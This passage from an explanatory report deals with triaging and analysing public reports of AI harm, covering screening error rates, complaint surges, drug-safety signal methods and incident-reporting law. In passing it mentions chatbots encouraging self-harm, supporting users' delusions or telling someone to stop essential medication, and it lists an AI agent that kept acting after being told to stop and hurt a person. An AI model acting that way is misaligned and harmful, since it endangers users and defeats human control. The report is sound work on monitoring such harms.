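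| Software has stopped a woman's benefits | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | $900 |
| A man sent money three months ago to a caller with his daughter's cloned voice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | $60,000 |

Ranking these reports by money lost would put the least urgent one first and the two most urgent ones last. The mother in Utah who called the FTC about her son had paid nothing for ChatGPT. The same loss also hurts some people more than others, and $900 may be all the woman on benefits has for rent. Most forms ask for the amount lost and a computer can sort by it, but it is more useful later, when an agency decides which companies to sue.

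The total can understate a serious danger. Suppose a healthy-sounding adult writes that a chatbot has persuaded him to stop taking his heart tablets from tomorrow. His report might score 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0, one point less in total than the report from the woman whose benefits stopped. The rule suggested above for the FTC should therefore override the total, so that staff act at once if someone could come to serious harm within days.

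Nobody has tested this scale, and giving the five questions equal weight is a guess. An office could start by having two people score the same 50 old reports separately. If they often differ by more than two points, the descriptions in the table need rewriting.

### What a quick screen catches

Someone has to read a report to score it properly, but an office with a backlog doesn't have time to read every report in full. It needs a quicker first check, such as a clerk skimming each report, a search for warning words or an AI model.

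Suppose 1,000 reports arrive in a week and 35 of them are urgent. The screen catches 90% of the urgent reports and wrongly marks 5% of the others as urgent.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | About 32 | About 48 | About 80 |
| Not marked | 3 or 4 | About 917 | About 920 |

Staff read the 80 marked reports first. At five minutes each, that takes less than seven hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. If they had picked 80 reports at random, they would have found about three urgent ones instead of 32.

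More than half of the reports the screen marks as urgent are not urgent. As with the police referrals discussed earlier, serious cases are so rare that false alarms can outnumber them even when the screen is good.

The three or four missed reports are more worrying. The office must not close any of the 920 unmarked reports based on the screen alone, and should set a deadline for reading each one, such as five working days after it arrived. It should also read a random 100 of them straight away.

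That random check has only about a one in three chance of finding any of the missed reports, so it won't help many people directly. Its main use is to show whether the screen still works. Over ten weeks, staff would check 1,000 unmarked reports and find about four urgent ones. If the screen began catching only 60% of urgent reports, they would find about 15. Without the check, they would notice only that the number of urgent reports it flagged had dropped from 32 a week to 21, and might mistake that for an improvement.

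One week's check can't show much by itself. Even if the screen had missed 25 urgent reports, a check of 100 reports would find none of them about one time in twenty.

### How well AI sorts reports

Nobody seems to have published figures on how accurately AI sorts reports of AI harm by urgency. The nearest evidence comes from medicine and from complaints about banks and lenders.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) tested how well AI models judge how urgently patients need care. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases, 9.8%, but it also wrongly marked 16.5% of the others as urgent. At those rates, the office in the example would still find about 32 of its 35 urgent reports, but staff would have to read about 190 reports instead of 80. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, missed 56.9% of urgent cases, which would be 20 of the 35. Gemini Pro raised few false alarms (6.0%) but missed 63.7% of the cases that needed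 any professional care. An office that looked only at false alarms would choose a model that misses many of the cases it needs to find. Newer models may do better, but the office would still need to measure both kinds of error on its own reports.

Models also differ in how likely they are to mark an unclear case as uncertain. *PSEBench* (2026) tested models on reports of patient safety events, 257 of which were deliberately uncertain. Several models, including GPT-5, classed more than 65% of the uncertain cases as reportable, and the medical model MedGemma 27B did so with 98.4%. A model like that would send too many reports to the next queue. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the models more likely to mark a case as uncertain, so that a person could look at it.

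*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system already in use that sorts messages about mothers and newborn babies. At first, a language model decided by itself whether a message was an emergency. Nurses could flag its mistakes, but staff had to read its reasoning message by message to find out why it had made them. Now the model only picks out symptoms and facts about the patient, using a vocabulary written by clinicians, and a fixed set of rules determines whether they indicate an emergency. The paper reports an over-escalation rate of 17.8%, with no increase in missed emergencies.

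The same design would suit the five questions above. A model could pick out the relevant facts and quote the sentence each one came from, and fixed rules could then calculate the score. If the office found that it was overlooking reports about people who had stopped taking medication, it could change one rule and see which old reports would move up.

The wording of a complaint can also affect the decision. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) used AI to rewrite 1,000 complaints about financial companies in 36 styles meant to sound like people of different ages, education levels, incomes and places. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each version deserved. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

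The systems slightly favoured styles that sounded older, better educated or better off, but the differences in how often they awarded money were at most half a percentage point. Changes in the facts affected their decisions far more. The main problem was therefore inconsistent treatment of individuals, with only a small bias against groups. Priest tested decisions about remedies, not urgency, and two of the systems were small, older models, but wording probably affects urgency scores at least slightly too.

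Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision didn't fix the inconsistency. It removed most of the gaps between groups in one system but reversed two of the gaps in another. The rewriting may also have changed important facts. Two AI models checked samples of the plain versions, and at least one flagged an important change in 6.5% of the texts, though both did so in only 0.2%. An AI summary could introduce similar errors, for instance by turning "he has stopped eating" into "he is eating less". Staff should have the original beside the summary and read it before they lower a report's priority.

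### When AI helps to write the reports

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for public services where demand has surged because people use AI. They had AI models search public information about 13 areas of government in 12 countries, which produced 2,288 candidate services. They kept a candidate only if AI could plausibly make the service easier to use, demand had changed in a way consistent with that, and an official or a credible outside source had attributed the change to AI.

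The final sample had 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions, and 10 of the cases involved regulatory complaints and reporting. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84. Requests had become longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters in German social court cases ran to over 4,000 pages.

Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that AI caused these surges. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those began rising before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The search also collected only cases where someone blamed AI, so it can't show how common such surges are. The researchers argue that if AI isn't responsible, many people in different countries must have independently made the same mistake. That is a fair point, but officials everywhere read the same news about AI, so their judgements may not be very independent.

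The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, dealt with 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before. The office believes the increase is partly because AI tools refer people to it when they ask for help with the EU administration. Inquiries rose much less, from 415 to 492. Many of the extra complaints may have been about things the office can't look into, and it has taken steps to reduce such complaints.

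The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service estimates, from an early look at a small sample, that AI helped with up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. It doesn't give the size of the sample, so the figure is a rough indication. Some of those replies were clearer and better organised as a result. Others cited laws or past decisions that don't exist, and caseworkers had to check them. The worst examples came from professional representatives, who can take up to 30% of a customer's compensation. Some answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages that contained multiple errors.

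### Six million complaints to one agency

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of people's borrowing. It received 352,400 complaints in 2019 and more than 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 88% of the 2025 complaints were about credit or consumer reporting.

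The agency can handle so many because it doesn't try to settle them. It forwarded 90% of the 2025 complaints to the company concerned, nearly always within a day. The company has 15 days to answer, or 60 if it sends an interim reply first. Companies closed 53% of the complaints with only an explanation, 37% with help other than money (such as correcting a record), and fewer than 1% with a payment.

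Forwarding every complaint to the company it is about is fast, and agency staff don't have to choose which to read first. But the first person to read each complaint works for that company. That may be fine for a wrong address on a credit record, but if a customer says that a lender's software keeps rejecting people like them, the company can answer that customer without anyone at the agency looking into the software.

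The CFPB's leadership blames much of the surge on abuse. The agency's annual report says that AI tools help "bad actors to flood the system with duplicative and spurious submissions". In June 2026 the CFPB also blamed credit repair firms, which charge people to improve their credit records, and social media influencers who encourage followers to complain. The lenders' trade association made a similar point in a comment letter to the agency, saying that its members hear from people who aren't their customers (AFSA, 2026).

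The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which works on behalf of low-income consumers, thinks the main cause is bad credit records. In its comments to the agency, NCLC (2026) cites a 2012 FTC study in which one in five consumers had a confirmed error in their credit report. With tens of millions of people affected, a small rise in the share who complain would add a huge number of complaints. NCLC also notes that companies flagged only about 3% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from an unauthorised third party.

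That 3% is out of date. In 2025, companies returned 10% of credit reporting complaints without a full answer, mostly because they suspected fraud. But one credit bureau made more than 90% of the returns for suspected fraud, so the increase may mostly reflect how that company uses the fraud category.

Even if every return was justified, abuse of this kind explains only a small part of the surge. Companies returned about 533,000 complaints in 2025 for suspected fraud or an unauthorised third party, while total complaints rose by about 3.4 million in a year. Duplicates that the CFPB or the companies identified don't explain the surge either, because the total excludes them. Complaints had also nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

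Companies can't spot every false complaint, and one that disputes accurate information may look genuine. Credit reporting complaints more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, but the number that the three big bureaus closed with non-monetary relief rose by only about 60%, from 1.3 million to 2.1 million. This could mean that more of the complaints were weak, or that the bureaus turned down more good ones.

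Both sides are probably partly right. The CFPB hasn't published a count of complaints written with AI, and a count wouldn't settle the dispute, because ordinary people use AI too. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites research by Sang and Bae showing that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT. The agency could learn much more by phoning a few hundred randomly chosen complainants and asking whether they filed the complaint, who helped them and what was wrong with their record.

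### Ways to cope, and whom they shut out

The table lists the main ways an office can deal with a surge. Most of them keep out some people with genuine reports.

| Response | What it helps with | Whom it could shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Mass filing | People short of money, such as a woman whose benefits have stopped |
| Length limits | 200-page submissions | People with complicated cases or trouble summarising them |
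| Identity checks | Fake names and repeat filing | People without their own phone or email address, and those who need to stay anonymous |
| Guided forms | Rambling or missing details | A few people whose harm doesn't fit the questions |
| More staff | Everything, slowly | Nobody, but it costs the most |
| AI that sorts or summarises | Reading time | People whose reports the system misjudges |

Fees are the worst choice for reports of harm. Someone applying for a tax refund may accept a charge because they expect to gain from it, but someone reporting a dangerous chatbot may get nothing, even though the information could protect other people. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests because so many AI-written ones were arriving. That is a poor model for an office that wants people to report harm, even if it is reasonable for information requests.

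The CFPB chose identity checks and warnings. People who create an online account must now confirm both an email address and a mobile number. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Kim (2026), Senators Andy Kim and Elizabeth Warren asked how this would work for older, homeless or disabled people who have neither, and for housing counsellors and legal aid staff who file for clients. If an AI harm office required the same checks, a man who reads his partner's phone could also see the confirmation code and learn that she is reporting him.

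Under the warnings, people are supposed to dispute an error with the credit bureau and wait 45 days before they complain. NCLC argues that the law doesn't require this, and that most people have already contacted the company. It also points out that about 30% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 were about improper use of a report, which the dispute process wasn't designed to handle. The CFPB once had a similar requirement, forwarding some credit complaints only if people could give a tracking number for their earlier dispute. It dropped the rule after finding that some people had lost the number or had trouble filing a dispute at all.

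The credit bureaus' trade association also wants limits on how many complaints can come from one internet address. Everyone who uses the computers at a public library may share one address, and all the clients of a debt adviser may too.

Offices favor these barriers because they can put them up quickly. In the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments added some barrier in 14, made small changes to the service in 13 and brought in AI tools in 21. The researchers didn't measure how well any of this worked. They expect barriers to stop most surges, but warn that barriers deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Some barriers will also get weaker as AI improves. Software can already solve many of the picture puzzles meant to block it, so an office that relies on difficult forms may mainly stop people rather than software.

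It seems best to let anyone make a first report of harm and to leave any checks until later. The office can take a short account without proof of identity, screen it for danger, and confirm who the person is only when they want a refund, a takedown or someone's data. It can limit the first account to a page or two and take longer evidence later. Ireland's data protection commissioners, who have also had a surge of complaints written with AI, already advise people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

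An office will still need more staff if genuine reports keep rising. It shouldn't try to shrink its backlog by changing what it counts. The CFPB now counts a complaint as backlog only after 30 days. It says it sends most complaints on the same day, so the definition may do little harm there. But if an AI harm office used it, a report about a man who has stopped eating could wait four weeks without appearing in the backlog. The office should instead publish how long urgent reports wait.

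### A report written with AI can still be true

A complaint about a benefits payment that really stopped may cite a court case invented by a chatbot. The false citation shows that the writer didn't check it, but staff can learn little from it about whether the money arrived. They can usually ignore the legal arguments and look for what happened, when, and who was involved.

Using AI may be the only way some people can complain. The Financial Ombudsman Service mentions people who are vulnerable, have trouble writing or face a language barrier. *AI in complaints*, guidance from Western Australia's ombudsman, tells agencies that it doesn't matter whether someone used AI if staff can understand the problem. If staff can't understand it, they should phone or write to ask the person to explain it in their own words. The office has put a similar request at the top of its own complaint form. It also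 suggests giving people a short chatbot prompt that asks for a simple, clear complaint in the person's own voice.

An office that handles AI harm has a special reason not to give AI-written reports lower priority. People who depend on a chatbot are likely to ask it to help write their reports, as the person in Washington state who complained to the FTC about ChatGPT apparently did. A filter that treated AI-written reports as spam would tend to remove those from the people most affected.

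The chatbot may also have changed the story, particularly if it is the one the person is complaining about. So when staff phone, they should ask which parts the chatbot wrote, whether it added or left out anything, and whether the person still has the original conversation.

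## Finding patterns in the reports

When staff have recorded enough reports, an analyst can look for a signal in them, such as several reports of delusions among people who use the same chatbot. Most of the methods come from drug safety and epidemiology. They work best for harm caused by a system's output or decision, because the company or office that runs the system usually knows how often people use it. They work less well for harm caused by a person using AI, such as a scam caller, because nobody counts the failed attempts.

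### Counting cases instead of reports

Several people may report the same case. The man who stopped eating could appear in reports from his sister, his doctor and a lawyer. At the end of 2025, EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, held 31.2 million reports about 17.9 million cases, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Counting each report as a separate case would have overstated the total by about 75%.

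Software can suggest duplicates by comparing the product, the date of the harm and the details of the story. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) states that no method catches every duplicate and recommends that a person also look through the reports. Staff should link duplicates under one case number and keep every original, because a near-copy may describe a separate harm, as one of the GPT-4o complaints did.

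The next step is to link different cases that may share a fault. The AI Incident Database calls an event a "variant" if its causes, harms and system resemble those of an earlier incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that suggests to the database's editors which existing incident a new report belongs to. An intake office could use similar software. It should link cases by product, version and underlying model, because if ten apps run on one faulty model, reports filed only by app name will look like ten small problems.

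Analysts also need a written definition of a case. For the chatbot, it might be "The user held a false belief for at least a week and the chatbot's replies supported it, as reported by the user or someone who knows them, or as shown in the chat log." Without a definition, one analyst will include a man who joked that ChatGPT was driving him mad, and another will leave him out.

Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and put the number of harms in the 2025 entries at between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of these harms came from two entries that summarised a wider problem, one of them about OpenAI's own figures on suicidal users. Only six of the 12 entries were about individual people. Harm therefore tripled or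 grew more than 5,000-fold from 2024 to 2025, depending on what counts as a case.

### The proportional reporting ratio

The *proportional reporting ratio* is the share of one product's reports that mention a harm, divided by the share of other products' reports that mention it. Evans, Waller and Davis developed it for the UK's reports of side effects in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001). An office can calculate it without knowing how many people use the product.

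The numbers in this example are invented, though seven in 200 is also the share of crisis reports among the ChatGPT complaints WIRED obtained.

| | Mention delusions | Don't mention them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about the chatbot | 7 | 193 | 200 |
| Reports about other software | 70 | 19,930 | 20,000 |

Delusions come up in 3.5% of the reports about the chatbot and 0.35% of the others, so the ratio is 10.

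With only seven reports, chance could have moved that figure a good deal. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* gives a formula for the 95% interval, which can be written as:

PRR × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a − 1/m + 1/c − 1/n))

Here a is 7, m is 200, c is 70 and n is 20,000. The square root is 0.39, and e^(1.96 × 0.39) is about 2.15. Dividing and multiplying 10 by 2.15 gives an interval of about 4.7 to 21.5. Even the low end is well above 1, the value for no difference.

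Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. The chatbot easily meets these thresholds, with a chi-squared of about 44. When Evans and colleagues applied the thresholds to 15 new drugs, they got 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, which suggests that the method finds real problems. Another 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17%, or about 82 signals, needed further evaluation.

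In the inquiry that follows, an investigator would read the seven reports in full, find out whether each person's delusions began before they used the chatbot, and ask the company for the logs. Most inquiries can be short. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, and its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed ones, 27 of which came from national authorities. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to new product information for patients and doctors, and 21 were still open.

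### What else can raise the ratio

A ratio of 10 doesn't mean that the chatbot makes delusions ten times as likely. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* points out that a patient's illness, rather than the medicine, may have caused the event. Similarly, people who are becoming unwell may spend their nights talking to a chatbot, but are less likely to spend them using a tax program.

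An analyst could try to allow for this by comparing the chatbot only with other chatbots. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about the others mention delusions. The ratio falls to about 1.2, and the signal disappears. But that could mean either that chatbots attract people who are already unwell or that all the chatbots have the same fault. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the same problem with cancer drugs, where comparing a drug only with other cancer drugs can hide its damage to the heart because the others damage the heart too. They advise starting with the full database and using narrower comparisons as a second check.

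Publicity can also produce a high ratio. Suppose a newspaper writes about the seven cases, and 14 more people realise that the same thing happened to them last year and report it. Now 21 of 214 reports mention delusions and the ratio is 28, although the chatbot hasn't changed. This probably happened with natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug linked to a rare brain infection. *Proportionate and disproportionate reporting of different infectious complications of disease modifying therapy* suggests that intense coverage of the infection made doctors more likely to report it. The late reports may all be true, so staff shouldn't discard them. They should record when the harm began as well as when the report arrived, and calculate the ratio separately for the months before and after the coverage.

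Unrelated complaints can hide a signal. If the company raises its prices and 800 customers complain about their bills, only seven of 1,000 reports mention delusions. The ratio drops to 2 and its interval, about 0.9 to 4.3, now includes 1, even though the same seven people are just as ill. An analyst who suspects this can leave out billing complaints for all products and recalculate the ratio.

### Reports, use and rates

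The ratio can't show how common a harm is. To estimate that, the analyst also needs to know the exposure, which is the number of people who could have been harmed, or the number of uses or decisions that could have caused the harm. If a chatbot has 10 million users and the office receives 50 reports a month, the rate is five reports per million users a month. If use and reports both triple, the rate stays the same, so the increase in reports isn't evidence that the chatbot has become more dangerous to each user. The count still matters for planning, because a crisis line would need enough staff for three times as many callers.

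Driverless cars illustrate the difference. US companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 of these reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, an increase of 90%. But they estimate that the cars' total mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so reported crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The mileage is partly guesswork because industry figures for 2025 were incomplete. Even if the cars drove a third fewer miles in 2025 than estimated, the rate would have fallen to about 8.2.

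Press reports are a poor substitute for mandatory ones. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the monthly count of driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which draws on press reports, with the collisions that companies must report to California. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The paper also used each series to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion", and the two agreed on 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may be because the press-based series also covers Teslas under human supervision and cars outside California.

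In the same study, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the number per million miles fell. The fall was small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that the cars became safer.

A benefits office can count its automated decisions, but an analyst studying a chatbot must ask the company for the number of users, conversations and hours of use, preferably by version. The choice of unit can change the result. If users and reports both triple but each user spends a third as long with the chatbot, reports per user stay the same while reports per hour triple. Either rate is a reliable guide to changes in harm only if the share of victims who report stays steady.

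For deepfakes, exposure is much harder to measure. Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the number of "stars" that eight deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a kind of bookmark, so it shows interest in a tool but not how many fakes people made with it. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk itself.

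### A method for judging trends

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate whether a harm is getting worse when the data are poor. The analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts. Their main example is about chatbots and self-harm.

| Part | What it specifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
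| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages these, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The periods to compare | 2024 and 2025 |

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. Tier 2 is an estimate that combines partial sources, and Tier 3 is a plausible range given by experts. In Tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. The weaker of the two estimates determines how much confidence the result deserves.

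Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate. The directions of the rate and of exposure then place the problem in one of four categories.

| | Exposure falling | Exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Concentrating | Escalating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Receding | Mitigating |

Escalating problems need urgent attention. Concentrating problems affect fewer people, but more severely, so they call for measures aimed at that group. The label "mitigating" can mislead, because total harm can still grow if use rises faster than the rate of harm falls. A fifth label, "unclassifiable", covers trends too small or uncertain to classify.

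### The chatbot case, step by step

Nobody publishes a count of the conversations in the example, so Mengesha and colleagues had to use Tier 2 evidence. They estimated from figures on ChatGPT's users and its share of web traffic that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this rate to all chatbots and estimated that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

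Next, based on OpenAI's published tests, they assumed the chatbot answered badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as newer models replaced older ones. That gives about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and the 4 million in 2025 mentioned earlier.

Exposure therefore tripled, while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7. The share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%, so the problem counts as "mitigating", even though there were 1.6 million more bad conversations than the year before.

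The researchers assumed that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. The 4 million could be anything from 2 to 8 million. They drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each result. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating, with "medium" confidence.

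The 58.6% figure is lower than the share of simulation draws that show an improvement, because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about the direction. In a recalculation from the same inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The 95% range for the change is still very wide, from a fall of about 80% to a rise of about 70%.

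The estimate of 4 million is probably too high, because OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations and they presumably do better in ordinary ones. The evidence that the rate fell also comes only from OpenAI's account of its own models. But if ChatGPT had about two thirds of the conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot's rate stayed at 60%, the overall share of bad answers would still have fallen, to roughly 42%. The average conversation therefore probably became safer, but teenagers using a companion app that hadn't improved would not have benefited. A separate question about teenagers would be needed to find out whether their conversations became safer too.

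The method also led the researchers to abstain from classifying harms several times. They couldn't classify wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, because nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police. They also couldn't classify deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000 in a year, but no one knows how many people saw a deepfake scam and ignored it. Abstaining is useful here because it shows which figure a regulator should ask for.

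### Estimating the cases on no list

*Capture and recapture* is a way to estimate how many cases nobody has recorded. Ecologists invented it to count animals. They catch some, mark them, let them go, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Epidemiologists use the same method with two lists of patients, checking how many people on one list also appear on the other.

Suppose the police in an invented city have a list of 120 victims of AI-made sexual images, and a helpline has a list of 80. Twelve people are on both. The police list therefore includes 12 of the helpline's 80 callers, or 15%. If it also includes 15% of all victims, there are 120 ÷ 0.15 = 800 in total. The general formula is:

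Total = first list × second list ÷ number on both

The two lists contain 188 different people, so about 612 victims are on neither. This estimate is rough because the lists overlap so little. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula that corrects for small numbers. Here it gives about 753 victims in total, with a 95% interval of 411 to 1,095.

The calculation works only if being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other, which is seldom true. Severe cases tend to be on both lists, as *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes about disease, and this makes the estimate too low. Referrals have the same effect. If six of the 12 people on both lists called the helpline only because the police gave them the number, then without referrals the helpline would have had 74 callers, six of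 them on the police list, and the estimate would have been 120 × 74 ÷ 6 = 1,480.

The estimate can also be too high. A woman who gets the picture removed through a helpline may see no reason to go to the police, which shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate. The same happens if staff fail to recognise a person who is on both lists. If they miss four of the 12 matches, perhaps because some callers gave a false name, the estimate rises to 1,200.

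An analyst with only two lists can't measure how far the lists depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, but found only one study that had done so. A third list for the city might come from schools or a platform. Combining the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would be a poor choice because both rely mostly on news stories, so a case in the headlines is likely to be in both.

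Even three good lists leave out people who had no chance of being on any of them. A woman who doesn't know that a fake picture of her exists, for example, won't report it to the police, the helpline or her school.

### When one report is enough

Under the thresholds above, two deaths can never count as a signal, because the minimum is three cases. Drug regulators therefore keep a list of events that deserve attention regardless of the statistics. The European Medicines Agency's list contains conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. It leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, because a single case would reveal little.

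An AI harm office could keep a similar list, with entries specific enough to point to the system:

- a chatbot gave someone a method of suicide or encouraged them to use it
- a chatbot told someone to stop taking essential medication
- an app made sexual images of a child
- an AI agent went on acting after someone told it to stop, and a person was hurt.

"Suicide" alone would be too broad, because many people who kill themselves will have used a chatbot that week for something unrelated. One report that fits the list should be enough to start an inquiry that day. The report may be false or incomplete, so the office should check the chat log before it blames the company.

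### When nobody reports

Some harms are too small or too hidden for anyone to report. Suppose a chatbot gives a million people slightly wrong tax advice and each loses $20. Together they lose $20 million, but few will notice and hardly anyone will fill in a form over $20. Even good analysts would not find the harm in the office's statistics.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are very common, or too diffuse or private for people to report. A survey can find victims who never contacted anyone, as the one on AI-made sexual images did. But respondents can't report a harm they don't know about, such as a credit score that is too low because of their postcode.

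For those harms, somebody has to test the system itself. An analyst could put 500 ordinary tax questions to the chatbot and have an accountant check the answers. If 40 are wrong, the office has found an error rate of 8% without needing any complaints.

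## Getting findings to those who can act, and testing the intake

An office that notices a pattern in reports usually can't fix the fault behind it. If seven people report that the same chatbot supported their delusions, the company can change the chatbot and a regulator may be able to require that, but the office that counted the reports can only pass on the finding. It has to decide whom to send it to, what to include and when to expect an answer.

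The finding should fit on a page or two. It should give the number of separate cases, the product and version, the exposure if known, how sure staff are of each fact, and any other explanation they haven't ruled out. It should end with a request that the recipient can accept or refuse, such as to get the seven chat logs from the company by a certain date. Recipients probably won't answer a letter marked "for your information", since it doesn't need a reply.

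### Learning and punishment

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It sets out seven choices the designer of a reporting system has to make. The last column below is a suggestion for an office that takes reports of AI harm from the public.

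| Dimension | Options | For a public AI intake |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Accountability, with a separate system for learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Anyone may report; a body with power over the company gets the findings |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety and rights |
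| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss, actual harm | Near misses and harm, with separate labels |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for the public, mandatory for companies |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | The reporter chooses |
| What happens afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Referral with a deadline, and a published summary |

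The policy goal affects most of the other choices. A pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway is unlikely to tell a regulator that might fine him, so the US has NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

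The US rail regulator copied the idea and also asked NASA to run it, but only 23 of the country's 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener to join, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions also help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, and AI developers' staff have almost none.

People harmed by AI are in a different position from the pilot. The woman whose benefits stopped has done nothing wrong, and she needs to report to a body that can make the benefits office act. But receiving many reports can make a regulator look bad, so some regulators may prefer not to collect them. The best arrangement is probably two systems, one that sends the public's reports to bodies with legal powers, and another that lets engineers admit near misses in confidence to an organisation that can't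 fine their employers.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a similar mix in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other people and groups could report voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could report through an easily accessible route. All three routes would follow the same minimum requirements. CSET thinks each route is inadequate alone, and points to healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. It also wants an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as safety boards do in transport.

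The common requirements matter because reporting systems multiply. Wei and Heim note that 22 US agencies have at least 45 rules, some of them overlapping, for reporting cybersecurity incidents. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model. It takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one point of contact and sends each to the right agency.

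### What companies must report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to tell the authorities about serious incidents. The deadline depends on the harm, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

- two days for a widespread infringement of the law or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
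- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

These are maximum time limits, and the company may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the European Commission immediately, whether or not it acts.

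The 2026 amendment kept these deadlines. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then. Companies also need to know what counts as a serious incident. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by August 2025, but when the Commission proposed the amendment later that year, it still listed the guidance as in preparation.

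In California, a developer of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, uses California's definition of an incident.

Most complaints people make would not trigger any of these duties. None of the cases in the table meets California's definition, so none meets New York's either. The answers for Article 73 assume that its rules on high-risk systems already apply.

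| Complaint | Would Article 73 require a report? |
|---|---|
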